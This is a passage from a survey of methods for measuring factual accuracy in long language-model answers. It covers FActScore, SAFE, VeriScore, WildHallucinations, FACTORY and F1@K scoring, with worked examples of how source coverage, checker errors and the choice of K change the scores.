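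A news report might contain the sentence "The health minister resigned on Tuesday after losing the prime minister's confidence." The resignation and the day can be confirmed as soon as newspapers report them, but the reason may stay in dispute for years. Min and colleagues suggest using a collection of news articles to check such text, but the articles would have to be from the right week. In tests for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, researchers asked chatbots the same questions every day. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study. Andy Burnham had taken over in July, so a verifier using a copy of Wikipedia from June would have marked the answer correct.

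A literature review might include the sentence "Most trials since 2015 have found the drug effective only in patients under 50." This claim may not appear in any of the trials' papers. To check it, a checker would have to find all the trials, decide which ones count and compare their results, which amounts to writing the review again. A correct sentence about how many patients one trial enrolled would pass, because the checker would need only that trial's paper.

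A legal memo might say, "Because the landlord knew about the broken stair, a court would probably hold him liable for the fall." A checker could look up what the landlord knew in the client's file and the rule on liability in the case law, but "probably" is a lawyer's estimate of what a judge will do. Splitting the sentence into three separate claims would also lose the reasoning that connects them, which the client is paying for.

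An instruction to a patient, such as "Given your kidney results, stop taking ibuprofen until we repeat the test", isn't true or false in the ordinary sense. Whether it is good advice depends on results that no public source contains, and two competent doctors might differ. Medical questions in research are often more general. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used six questions on each of 200 common conditions, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are, and included only conditions with a Wikipedia page. An encyclopedia can answer those questions. For more personal ones, researchers usually use a rubric written by physicians instead.

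A data analysis might conclude that sales fell by 8% after a price rise, mainly because older customers left. A program could recompute the 8% if it knew which months and shops to include. The cause is harder to check, since older customers may have left for some other reason. In the Full Fact tests, Gemini got a figure wrong. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. TRT Haber explains that this was the total up to 1 August (14,526) minus the arrivals in July (2,316). The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. A checker could catch this error by looking up the official half-year figure, but would have to redo the calculation if nobody had published one. *Non-factuality long-form hallucination benchmark*, a student project proposal from the University of Oxford, names data analysis as a possible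 test of hallucinations that neither a knowledge base nor a web search can confirm or refute.

### "Not found" and "false"

Failing to find support for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. FActScore uses one label, "Not-supported", both for claims that Wikipedia contradicts and for claims it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI that carried this label. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the only evidence was that Wikipedia didn't mention them. One of these was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra*, but her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. Five others were subjective statements. Three more were annotators' mistakes, including a true claim about Zamfir Arbore that is on the page of the newspaper he worked for but not on his own.

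A source's omission of a claim is good evidence against the claim if the source would almost certainly have included it were it true. For example, if a full list of an actress's films omits *Cleopatra*, she probably wasn't in that film. Omission is much weaker evidence for people with short Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT mentioned a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention, but Min and colleagues found the book in Google Books.

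A simple calculation shows how much coverage matters. Let p be the share of a model's claims that are true, and c the share of those true claims that the source contains. Suppose the verifier makes no mistakes and the source contains no false claims. Then

score = p × c

share of rejected claims that are really false = (1 − p) / (1 − pc)

| True claims (p) | Coverage (c) | Score | Rejected claims that are false |
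|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 71% |
| 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 90% | 60% | 54% | 22% |

"Not found" nearly always means "false" when a weak model is checked against a full source, but when a good model is checked against a thin source, almost four in five rejected claims are true. Patchy sources are normal in specialised fields, so the problem is largest where people would most like a check. Coverage can also reverse a ranking. A model with 90% true claims, nearly all well known (c = 95%), scores 85.5%, while a better model with 95% true claims that includes more obscure detail (c = 80%) scores 76%.

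Reporting contradicted claims and missing claims separately would partly solve this problem. In the last row of the table, contradicted claims make up at most 10% of the total, while contradicted and missing claims together make up 46%. Readers would then know that the true error rate lies between the two figures, and could use the width of the gap to judge how far to trust the source. But a judge model sometimes treats a missing claim as a contradicted one. In one legal example from *HalluHard*, the judge found a court's opinion online but could not confirm its volume and page in the printed law reports. It marked the reference as wrong, but a human checker found that it was right.

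Another approach checks claims without a source. Tian and colleagues turn each claim into a question, have a model answer it 20 times, and use the share of the most common answer as an estimate of truth. The question must be precise, because a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would make it look unsure about the instrument. This method works for any subject, but it measures confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong. Min and colleagues tried a similar method, in which a verifier compared each claim with other answers from the same model. It found unsupported claims in ChatGPT's biographies with an F1 of 48.4, compared with 61.9 for the same verifier with Wikipedia passages. Wikipedia describes the architect Samuel Oboh as Canadian, but this method accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because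 of his name.

### Inferences and judgements

Some statements are well supported even though no single passage contains them. To confirm that a man died at 83, an annotator may need his birth date from one sentence and his death date from another. A search for passages that resemble the claim may return only one of the dates. This is still an easy case, because everyone who sees both dates will agree.

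Annotators can disagree about whether a source supports a claim when the inference is likely but not certain. Such inferences accounted for 16% of the disagreements that Min and colleagues analysed. For example, one claim was that the cricketer Jack Leach had "since become" a member of the England Test team. He was a member, but the source left the timing unclear. Another 11% of disagreements arose from differences in how strictly annotators read the claims, and 21% from subjective claims.

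Two examples from *HalluHard* show how hard it is to set the right level of strictness. In the first, an answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on helping struggling physics students, and added sample prompts such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The benchmark's judge rejected the claim because those prompts are not in the book. Another judge, OpenAI's model with web search, accepted them as examples of Dweck's general advice, and the human annotators agreed. In the second example, an answer cited a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on puns in brand names. The benchmark's judge accepted the claim, but a human checker rejected it because the court had not set such a rule. The judge was too strict in the first case and too lenient in the second, so changing its overall strictness would fix one error and make the other more likely.

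Telling sound inference from hallucination matters most in legal memoranda and literature reviews, where readers want the writer to go beyond the sources. If a metric treated every inference not stated in the sources as a hallucination, a memorandum that only copied passages from judgments would get the best score. Accepting any plausible inference would let through an invented rule that sounded plausible.

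Judgements are even harder to check against a source. No passage can establish that a treatment is the best choice for one patient or that a line of research has stalled. A writer can make such a statement checkable by attributing it, for example to a national guideline that recommends the treatment. A verifier can then check whether the writer reported the guideline correctly, but not whether the treatment suits the patient.

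### What human labels cost

Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, or about $4 per biography. Tian and colleagues, citing the FActScore study, report that fact-checkers needed about nine minutes per biography and that all 505 biographies cost about $2,000. These figures are consistent, since nine minutes at $25 an hour is $3.75 and 505 × $4 is $2,020. With 26 to 41 claims in an average biography, each claim took 13 to 21 seconds and cost 10 to 15 cents.

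Research answers take far longer to check. The two annotators for *HalluHard* needed around ten hours for about 120 claims from ten answers, because they had to understand the academic papers first. It is unclear whether this means ten hours each or ten hours combined, so the table gives a range.

| | Biographies | Research answers |
|---|---|---|
| One person's time per claim | 13 to 21 seconds | 2.5 to 5 minutes |
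| One person's time per answer | 9 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes |
| One person's time for 505 answers | 76 hours | 250 to 505 hours |
| Cost of 505 answers | about $2,000 | $3,800 to $12,600 at $15 to $25 an hour |

Part of the difference arises because the students also had to pick out the claims, while the people who checked the biographies were given them. Even so, a research claim took roughly ten to twenty times as long. The hourly rate would also be higher in other fields. If a lawyer charged $200 an hour and worked at the students' pace, 505 answers would cost $50,000 to $101,000, and a second opinion on each would double that.

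A smaller sample is cheaper but tells researchers less. If a program agrees with people on a share a of n claims, the margin of error on that share (at 95% confidence) is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

With 88% agreement on 120 claims, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. Researchers need about 1,000 claims to reduce it to 2 points, which is 42 to 85 hours of work per annotator at the students' pace. The real margin is wider, because claims from the same answer often share a source and are wrong together.

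Existing human labels rarely make up for the lack of an automatic check. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Nearly half concerned summaries, which annotators compare with the source document. Only seven papers checked statements against outside knowledge. The papers reported no figure for agreement between annotators for 27 of the evaluations, and only six gave examples in their annotation guidelines. Researchers testing a verifier for legal or medical writing can reuse little of this work.

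### Grading by fact-checkers

Professionals graded chatbots' answers in Full Fact's benchmark. For ten weeks, the charity's fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. For the first report, Full Fact wrote its own benchmark answers to 22 questions, and its team annotated the chatbots' repeated answers by hand. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, its description of the project, Full Fact promises the same editorial standards that it applies to politicians and the media.

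Asking five chatbots 22 questions a day for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers. Checking them from scratch, at nine minutes each, would take 1,155 hours. Repeating the questions makes the work manageable, because checkers can research a benchmark answer once and reuse it for every later reply to that question. The saving depends on keeping the benchmark answers up to date, since facts can change, as when Britain changed its prime minister during the study.

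The fact-checkers graded factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on democratically important questions, so they could record errors that checking each claim separately would miss. For example, several chatbots gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A verifier could find an official page to support each statement, but a reader in another part of the country would get the wrong rule. Reading answers this closely limits how many topics a study can cover, and 22 questions about British public life can't show how a chatbot performs on tax law or chemistry.

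For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists took part in the assessment. Few academic groups could organise so many qualified graders, and any update to the study requires them again.

### Why each field needs new labels

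Suppose a verifier accepts a share t of the true claims and a share f of the false ones. If a share p of all claims is true, the score will be

s = pt + (1 − p)f

and a researcher who knows t and f can recover the true share:

p = (s − f) / (t − f)

On biographies, a good verifier might accept 95% of true claims (t) and 10% of false ones (f). If 80% of the claims in a set of biographies are true, it gives a score of 78%. Suppose someone runs the same verifier on legal memoranda in which 80% of the claims are also true. Its search finds less evidence, so t drops to 70%, and it more often accepts false claims that cite real cases that don't support them, so f rises to 30%. The score is 62%. Correcting it with the rates from biographies gives 61%, so the memoranda look much worse than they are. Correcting it with the right rates gives 80%, but a researcher can learn those rates only by having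 people label claims from legal memoranda.

The numbers in this example are invented, but verifiers do fail in different ways in different fields. In research answers, the judge in *HalluHard* sometimes rejected a real paper because the answer gave its last page as 644 instead of 645. In law, the judge's most common problem with references was that the web search returned too little evidence. For coding, *HalluHard* abandoned checking separate claims.

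The benchmark's makers tested the judge again for law. One person reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 86% of those on whether the source supported the claim, close to the 88% agreement on research questions. This is encouraging, but the reviewer saw the judge's decision first, which probably raised the figure. The makers report no such test for medical guidelines or coding, so the scores for those two fields rest on the assumption that the judge works equally well there.

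### Can stronger models do the judging?

Some researchers and companies would reply that this expense is becoming unnecessary. A current model can search the web, open full documents and decide when it has enough evidence. Zhao and colleagues' checker, which could search the web, agreed with people far more often than FActScore did. Human labels also contain errors. In the study by Min and colleagues, 21% of the disagreements between annotators were plain mistakes. In *HalluHard*, the program that extracts claims found every claim that the two students found, plus three valid ones that both had missed. If a model makes fewer mistakes than an annotator, a disagreement between them may be the annotator's error.

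Forum AI already works this way. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes how the company asked former officials, economists, journalists and other experts what a good answer about news looks like, then adjusted a set of AI judges until they matched the experts' consensus 86% of the time. That figure is the company's own, and if it was measured on the same answers used for the adjustments, the judges would probably do worse on new ones.

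The evidence is less favourable for disputed public claims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which is harder than deciding whether a source supports a claim. They struggled, but did better when researchers gave them selected evidence, which fits the earlier finding that search causes more errors than reading. In a 2026 trial, the charity Full Fact tested three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, and counted dozens of major errors in their assessments of false claims.

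The optimistic view is probably right for the large and growing class of claims that a public document plainly confirms or contradicts. Newer models should also be better judges than GPT-5 mini, which HalluHard used. But better search can't help when the evidence isn't on the web, as with a patient's test results, or doesn't exist yet, as with a court's ruling next year.

To establish the view for a new field, researchers would need answers from that field written by current models, and at least two qualified people to label the claims without seeing the verifier's output. The labels should cover everything the program does, including the splitting and the search, because a verifier that does well on hand-picked passages may fail on the ones it finds itself. Some claims should be too new or obscure for anyone to have published a verdict on them, because a model with web access could otherwise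 look up the verdict.

The results should give t and f separately, because an overall agreement rate can mislead. In a field where people reject 80% of claims, a program that rejects every claim agrees with them 80% of the time. A fair pass mark is the rate at which experts agree with one another. If three lawyers label the same claims, and the model agrees with each of them about as often as they agree with one another, it can reasonably substitute for a fourth lawyer on that kind of claim.

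## Checking claims on any topic by web search

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Jerry Wei and colleagues checked claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia, which covers some subjects poorly. They published a set of prompts called LongFact and a checker called the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). Much of the later work on long answers uses one of the two or tries to fix its flaws.

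### LongFact and SAFE

GPT-4 wrote LongFact's 2,280 prompts, which cover 38 topics. Some are about concepts and others about objects, such as a person, place or organisation. One prompt is "Can you provide an overview of the International Monetary Fund?" To get long answers, researchers add a request for as many details and examples as possible, as in *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to write more accurately.

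SAFE first splits an answer into claims, using nearly the same instructions as FActScore. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, FActScore's splitter can produce "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. That claim is hard to check by web search because it doesn't name him. A third step drops claims that aren't worth checking. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that GPT-4 takes 35 minutes per 100 claims for this preparation if it handles them one after another.

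For each remaining claim, a language model writes a search query and receives snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows under each result. The model reads them and writes another query. After five rounds, according to *HalluHard*, the model decides whether the snippets support the claim. An answer with 40 claims therefore takes 200 searches.

The choice of search engine mattered less for LongFact than one might expect. To save money, *FactAlign* replaced Google with a Wikipedia search when checking answers to the prompts about objects. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. The counts could differ in size despite these correlations, but Wikipedia evidently covers most of the subjects in these prompts. The wider range of topics came mainly from the prompts, and Google is important only for subjects without a Wikipedia page. Song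 and colleagues also point out that Jerry Wei and colleagues had tested SAFE only on FActScore's biographies, so its accuracy on the other topics was an assumption.

### Verdicts from snippets

A checker that reads only search snippets can miss support for a true claim or find apparent support for a false one. Suppose an answer correctly states that a bridge carried 41,000 vehicles a day in 1998, and the figure is in a table on page 60 of a transport report. A search may find the report, but if the snippet shows only its opening lines, the checker marks the claim as unsupported. Or suppose an answer states that a museum opened in 1962, but its founders only bought the land that year and opened the building in 1965. A snippet that reads "City Museum, 1962, gift of the founders" would seem to confirm the false date. These examples are invented, but *HalluHard* describes both kinds of error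 as more likely on niche and technical claims. Its judge opens the full pages instead, and agreed with human annotators somewhat more often than SAFE did.

Song and colleagues measured how often search snippets can settle whether a claim is true. Three annotators judged 320 claims from model answers, using up to ten search results per claim. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Song and colleagues then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported", although the search results had contradicted only 9 of its 144 claims.

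All three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they labelled in common, so people can judge consistently whether snippets support a claim. But they can agree on that and still be wrong about whether the claim is true.

Snippets work worst on claims that connect several facts. The claims in FActScore's biographies average 7 words, while those in GPT-4's answers to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five average 12. One longer claim was that people in Japan encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so the program marked the claim as unsupported. Another was that a win at a karate championship in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the win and the reputation without learning whether the win strengthened the reputation.

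### Extracting only verifiable claims

FActScore and SAFE try to check nearly everything in an answer, which makes little sense when the text mixes facts with advice, comparisons or personal stories. One answer in Song and colleagues' paper compares the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape. No web page is likely to support this harmless comparison, so a checker that extracts it as a claim may count it as a hallucination.

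VeriScore, their replacement, extracts only verifiable claims, defined as those that describe a single event or state with the details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. The extractor takes one sentence at a time, but also reads up to three sentences before it and one after so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to. The program then searches the web once for each claim, using the claim as the query, and judges the claim from up to ten results.

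Three annotators compared VeriScore's and SAFE's lists of claims for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. The comparison was a little unfair to SAFE. Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save time, and that step might have removed some of the statements the annotators disliked. (They also found that it removes claims that deserve checking.)

The next table gives the number of verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to different kinds of prompt, and the VeriScores of two models. K is the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full recall.

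| Prompts | Claims per sentence | K | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a passage from a recent non-fiction book | 2.31 | 24 | 70.9 | 52.4 |
| LongFact | 2.24 | 32 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| Biographies | 2.08 | 26 | 56.7 | 30.0 |
| History questions from Reddit | 1.90 | 21 | 61.4 | 41.2 |
| Requests for simple explanations from Reddit | 1.71 | 21 | 71.7 | 58.8 |
| Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT | 0.92 | 11 | 51.5 | 54.8 |
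| Short stories | 0.03 | – | – | – |

The stories contain about one verifiable claim in every 33 sentences, so a factuality metric has almost nothing to measure. On ordinary conversations, a model with 7 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-4o. This may be chance, since there were 50 answers per task, but Song and colleagues found that a model's rank on one task does not reliably predict its rank on another, and they recommend testing on several. In their results, however, the biography ranking of the 16 models was the closest to the average ranking. Its rank correlation with the average was 0.83, against 0.56 for conversations, although the average includes biographies.

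Checking 400 GPT-4o answers this way with commercial models cost $1,038, or $2.60 an answer, modestly less than the roughly $4 per biography that Min and colleagues had paid people. Song and colleagues then trained two small open models to do the extraction and checking without those fees. The trained checker reached an F1 of 0.841 against the human labels. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is an attempt to speed up the procedure. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models to state only what they know, still uses VeriScore as its main metric, now with GPT-5 as the checker.

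### Subjects that users mention

Prompts that GPT-4 invents may have little to do with what people ask. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took its subjects from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots. Language models picked out the proper names and removed those with more than one meaning. The 7,917 that remained include Nigeria, Crohn's disease, a driving school and a podcast called Dentaverse. For 52% of them, the evidence included no Wikipedia page.

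For each name, Zhao and colleagues downloaded the top ten pages from a Google search and kept the usable ones, about six on average. The checker follows FActScore's steps but retrieves passages from these stored pages, so it can find evidence deep in a page and checks every model's answers against the same pages. Repeating the check takes fairly little work because it doesn't need a new search for each claim.

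They tested 15 models from 2024. For the eight models whose results they split by whether the subject had a Wikipedia page, answers were less accurate on subjects without one. Among the five largest categories of subject, 13 of the 15 models were least accurate on people. The gap was small for GPT-4o, but for Mistral 7B, 59% of claims about people were supported, compared with 86% of claims about computing. Testing only on biographies can therefore make a weak model look less accurate than it is on most other subjects.

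Access to web search did not always raise a model's score. Sonar-Large, which is Llama 3 70B with a search engine attached, scored 85.2%, while Llama 3 70B alone scored 87.0%. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported claims from two other models with web search and found that for 44% of them, the model had the right page but misreported its contents.

Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 93.4% against GPT-4o's 92.3%, but it declined 27% of the prompts, while GPT-4o declined 5%. On the 5,891 subjects that all five leading models answered, GPT-4o scored 95.1% and Claude 3 Haiku 93.7%. Zhao and colleagues also report a strict score, the share of subjects on which every claim is supported, counting a refusal as a failure. GPT-4o's strict score on the same 5,891 subjects was 39.7%. If its errors had been spread randomly across about 27 claims per answer, the score would have been lower,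 around 26% (0.951 to the power 27), so some answers contain several errors and others none.

The checker made mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the claims it rejected from three models on 50 subjects and found that 19% to 27% of the rejections were wrong. In one case, the checker rejected the claim that a Canon camera has a touch screen with 4.2 million dots, although the page it was using gave "4,200,000-dot". Correcting for these errors would lower Haiku's rate of unsupported claims from 6.6% to about 4.9%. But Zhao and colleagues reviewed only rejections, so the number of false claims the checker accepted is unknown.

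Web pages also contradict each other. One describes Dongmei Zhang as assistant managing director of Microsoft Research Asia, another as deputy managing director. Such conflicts accounted for 18% of the 119 unsupported claims. Conflicts within Wikipedia had been rare enough for Min and colleagues to ignore.

WildHallucinations takes its subjects from users but replaces their questions with a fixed prompt, "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [subject]." Zhao and colleagues chose this form because answers about a named thing are easier to check than answers to open questions. They also dropped names for which they found no usable web page. The benchmark is close to the biography task, but with a much wider choice of subjects.

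### Prompts that people have reviewed

Some of LongFact's prompts are faulty. One is about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which was signed in 1494, before the country existed. Another is about who Emilia Chico is, and she isn't a known public figure. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples and offers a replacement from Meta with 10,156 human-reviewed prompts.

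The questions were based on the titles of Wikipedia pages. For each title, a program retrieved related text and a language model wrote questions from it. The program then tried the questions on Llama models, checked the answers with a version of VeriScore, and kept only questions for which less than 60% of the claims in the answers had support. Then 39 annotators spent about five minutes reviewing each question. They removed or rewrote about 20% of the questions because they were ambiguous, unanswerable, hypothetical or likely to have a different answer next year. One of the final questions is about the difficulties Benni McCarthy met in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City, and how the team did in the league and cup.

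Chen and colleagues then tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with access to retrieved passages. People used a search engine to judge 100 sentences per model on each set of prompts. Each sentence took about 12 minutes, so judging one model on one set took about 20 hours. The third set, FactBench, consists of prompts that a program selected from existing datasets.

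| Prompts | Claims with support |
|---|---|
| LongFact | over 90% for most models |
| FactBench, hard part (532 prompts) | about 85% |
| FACTORY | about 75% |
| FACTORY, hard part (421 prompts) | about 60% |

The hard part consists of prompts on which Claude and GPT models had already reached only about 50% precision, so low scores for such models are partly a result of the selection. Chen and colleagues also call the other 40% of claims "not factual", but their description of the task says that annotators could not find support for those claims online. Selecting questions with VeriScore will tend to keep those whose evidence is hard to find as well as those that models get wrong.

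Still, people did the final checking, and on LongFact the same kind of checking gave scores over 90%. Chen and colleagues found no large differences in answer length between the sets, so length does not explain the drop. They also broke some hard prompts into simple questions about each name in them. GPT-4o and Claude did better on these questions, but not as well as they do on older benchmarks, which suggests the models lacked some of the facts and also had trouble combining the facts they had.

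Reviewing the prompts makes a score easier to interpret, since a model can't answer an unanswerable question correctly. About 16% of FactBench's hard prompts contain words such as "best" or "top" and probably ask for an opinion. A checker will find little support for an opinion, so part of FactBench's difficulty may be unrelated to hallucination.

### Error rates near one per cent

*HalluHard* cites a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact for the GPT-5 family without web access, as evidence that the benchmark has become too easy. OpenAI's chart confirms that rate for gpt-5-thinking. The table shows the model's figures without web access beside those OpenAI reports with web access and those from real use in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

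| Model | LongFact concepts, no web | LongFact objects, no web | LongFact concepts, web | LongFact objects, web | ChatGPT traffic, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | – | – | 12.9% |

When neither model could browse, the older GPT-4o had a slightly lower error rate on LongFact than gpt-5-thinking. A *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* noted this. In ChatGPT traffic, GPT-4o's error rate was almost three times that of gpt-5-thinking. It was about equal to o3's there, although o3 had made around seven times as many errors as GPT-4o on LongFact. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, the grading may differ, and GPT-4o could browse in the traffic data but not on LongFact. Even so, a benchmark on which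 GPT-4o does as well as gpt-5-thinking is no longer much use for telling good models apart.

LongFact scores for models from 2026 are scarce. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists only one, 0.980 for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, and marks it as self-reported and unverified. The score is hard to use because it could be either precision or F1@K with an unknown K.

A rate near 1% is good evidence that a model rarely invents things about well-documented subjects, but many of its long answers can still contain an error. If each answer has 40 claims and each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%). The checker's errors add doubt, as they did for biographies. If a checker rejected only false claims but caught 60% of them, a measured rate of 1.1% would mean a true rate of 1.8%, a difference larger than the gap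 between gpt-5-thinking and GPT-4o.

The rate also does not carry over to other subjects or smaller models. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that 61.9% of the claims Qwen3-8B made in biographies and answers to WildHallucinations prompts were incorrect. When Zhao and colleagues ran WildHallucinations in 2024, only 21% of the claims made by Llama 3 8B, an older model of the same size, were unsupported. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. The 2025 figure includes biographies, and the two groups used different programs to extract and check claims, so scores on a benchmark of the same name may not be comparable between papers.

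### F1@K and the choice of K

LongFact's score, F1@K, combines precision and recall, as LongWiki's does. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. Two example answers can show how much the score depends on K. The short one has 20 claims, 19 supported and 1 unsupported, and the long one has 80 claims, 64 supported and 16 unsupported.

| | Precision | F1@20 | F1@64 | F1@178 |
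|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 95% | 95% | 45% | 19% |
| Long answer | 80% | 89% | 89% | 50% |

The short answer gets the better score if K is 20 facts and a much worse one if K is 64. The choice of K also changes published scores. In Bang and colleagues' account of the LongFact results, GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 when K is 64 and 66.4 when K is 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64. *FactAlign* used a K of 100, so its scores can't be compared with either set.

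Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of prompt, using the median number of claims that the tested models produced. This is more sensible than expecting 64 facts for every question, but it makes the target depend on which models are tested. Adding a few wordy models raises K, and other models can then lose points even though their answers haven't changed. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead, which gives a somewhat lower target.

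Longer answers also still tend to score higher. Two versions of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and 43.5 on VeriScore, a difference Song and colleagues attribute to length. The first wrote about 16 sentences per answer and the second about 9. They call it debatable whether longer answers are better, because later claims in long answers tend to be less accurate.

F1@K is attractive because it needs only the number K in addition to a precision score. But an answer about a cyclone could reach K supported facts with rainfall figures alone and never mention that anyone died.

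### Weighing the missing facts

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that how much a good answer should contain depends on the question, and can't be inferred from what models usually write. Their program makes a list of facts for each question instead. It retrieves pages about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the subject). With r and s for the two ratings, and equal weight on both, the importance of a fact is

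w = (r − 1)/4 + (s − 1)/4

and recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list.

Suppose the list for the cyclone question has four facts, with these ratings for relevance and salience: the number of deaths (5 and 5), the damage to crops (4 and 4), the top wind speed (3 and 2), and the date on which forecasters named the storm (2 and 1). Their importance is 2, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.25, for a total of 4.5. An answer that covers only the first two facts and one that covers only the last two both have an ordinary recall of 50%, but their weighted recalls are 78% (3.5/4.5) and 22% (1/4.5), respectively.

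Jafari and colleagues tested six fairly small models on biographies, 200 prompts from LongFact and 200 from LongForm, whose prompts a language model wrote from existing documents. The models covered the most important fact on a list more reliably than the full list. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact their table shows higher recall than precision for three of the six models.

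The precision figures look too low. GPT-4o mini gets 38.6% on LongFact and 13.3% on biographies, whereas the larger models in FACTORY's human evaluation mostly exceeded 90% on LongFact. The program probably rejects many true claims because it checks them only against the pages it retrieved for the question and doesn't search for each claim. The recall figures depend on the same pages, which yielded only 7.4 facts per LongFact prompt on average. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing or noisy pages distort the result. Unlike a precision score, their method needs a search that finds nearly everything important about a subject and a model whose ratings of importance people would accept. They do not report a comparison with human ratings.

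### Grouping, order and coverage

Even a weighted list assumes that an answer should contain each particular fact. Asked which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, two people could give good answers without naming a single dish in common. GAMUT, the benchmark of everyday questions about photographs, has rubrics that allow for this. Chen and colleagues sort the contents of a good answer into five types:

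- a single fact, such as what the object in the photograph is;
- a strict list, in which every item is necessary, such as the main ingredients of a dish;
- a flexible list, from which an answer needs enough items but no particular one;
- a process, whose steps have to come in the right order;
- a relationship, such as how one option compares with another.

A list or process can also include an overall point, such as that a dish essentially always contains some kind of red meat. Each item has one of three levels of importance. Fixed rules then turn the whole structure into about 15 simple checks per question, because judge models are more consistent on narrow checks than when they judge a whole answer. A process becomes one check for each step and another for the order.

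For example, a flexible list of seven dishes at the highest level of importance becomes one top-level check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and seven middle-level checks, one per dish. The three levels count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the final score. If the rubric's only other item is a minor background fact, and the answer omits it, an answer that mentions one dish scores 0.3 × 1/7, or 4%. With two dishes it scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 2/7, or 69%, and with five it scores 81%. Its precision could be 100% in all three cases.

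These structures are common in GAMUT, where 86% of questions have a flexible list, 49% have a strict list and 17% have a process. Only 2% of questions need just single facts.

The results show how much a precision score can miss. GPT-4o contradicted 3.4% of the checks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.1%, so GPT-4o, the older model, looks slightly better on errors alone. But GPT-4o omitted the required content in 54.3% of the checks and Gemini in 29.2%. Overall, GPT-4o scored 34.2% and Gemini 58.7%. Part of the difficulty is recognising what is in the photograph. When Chen and colleagues named the subject in the question and removed the picture, Gemini's overall score rose to 73.7% and GPT-4o's to 56.5%. They describe the gain as roughly constant across models, though it ranged from 6.8 to 22.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from third place to fifth.

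Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked all 14 models identically, and their scores for each model differed by at most 1.8 points. Qwen3-VL 235B, a weaker judge, gave scores 4 to 11 points higher and reversed the order of a few adjacent models. The ranking is therefore unlikely to reflect one judge's biases, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

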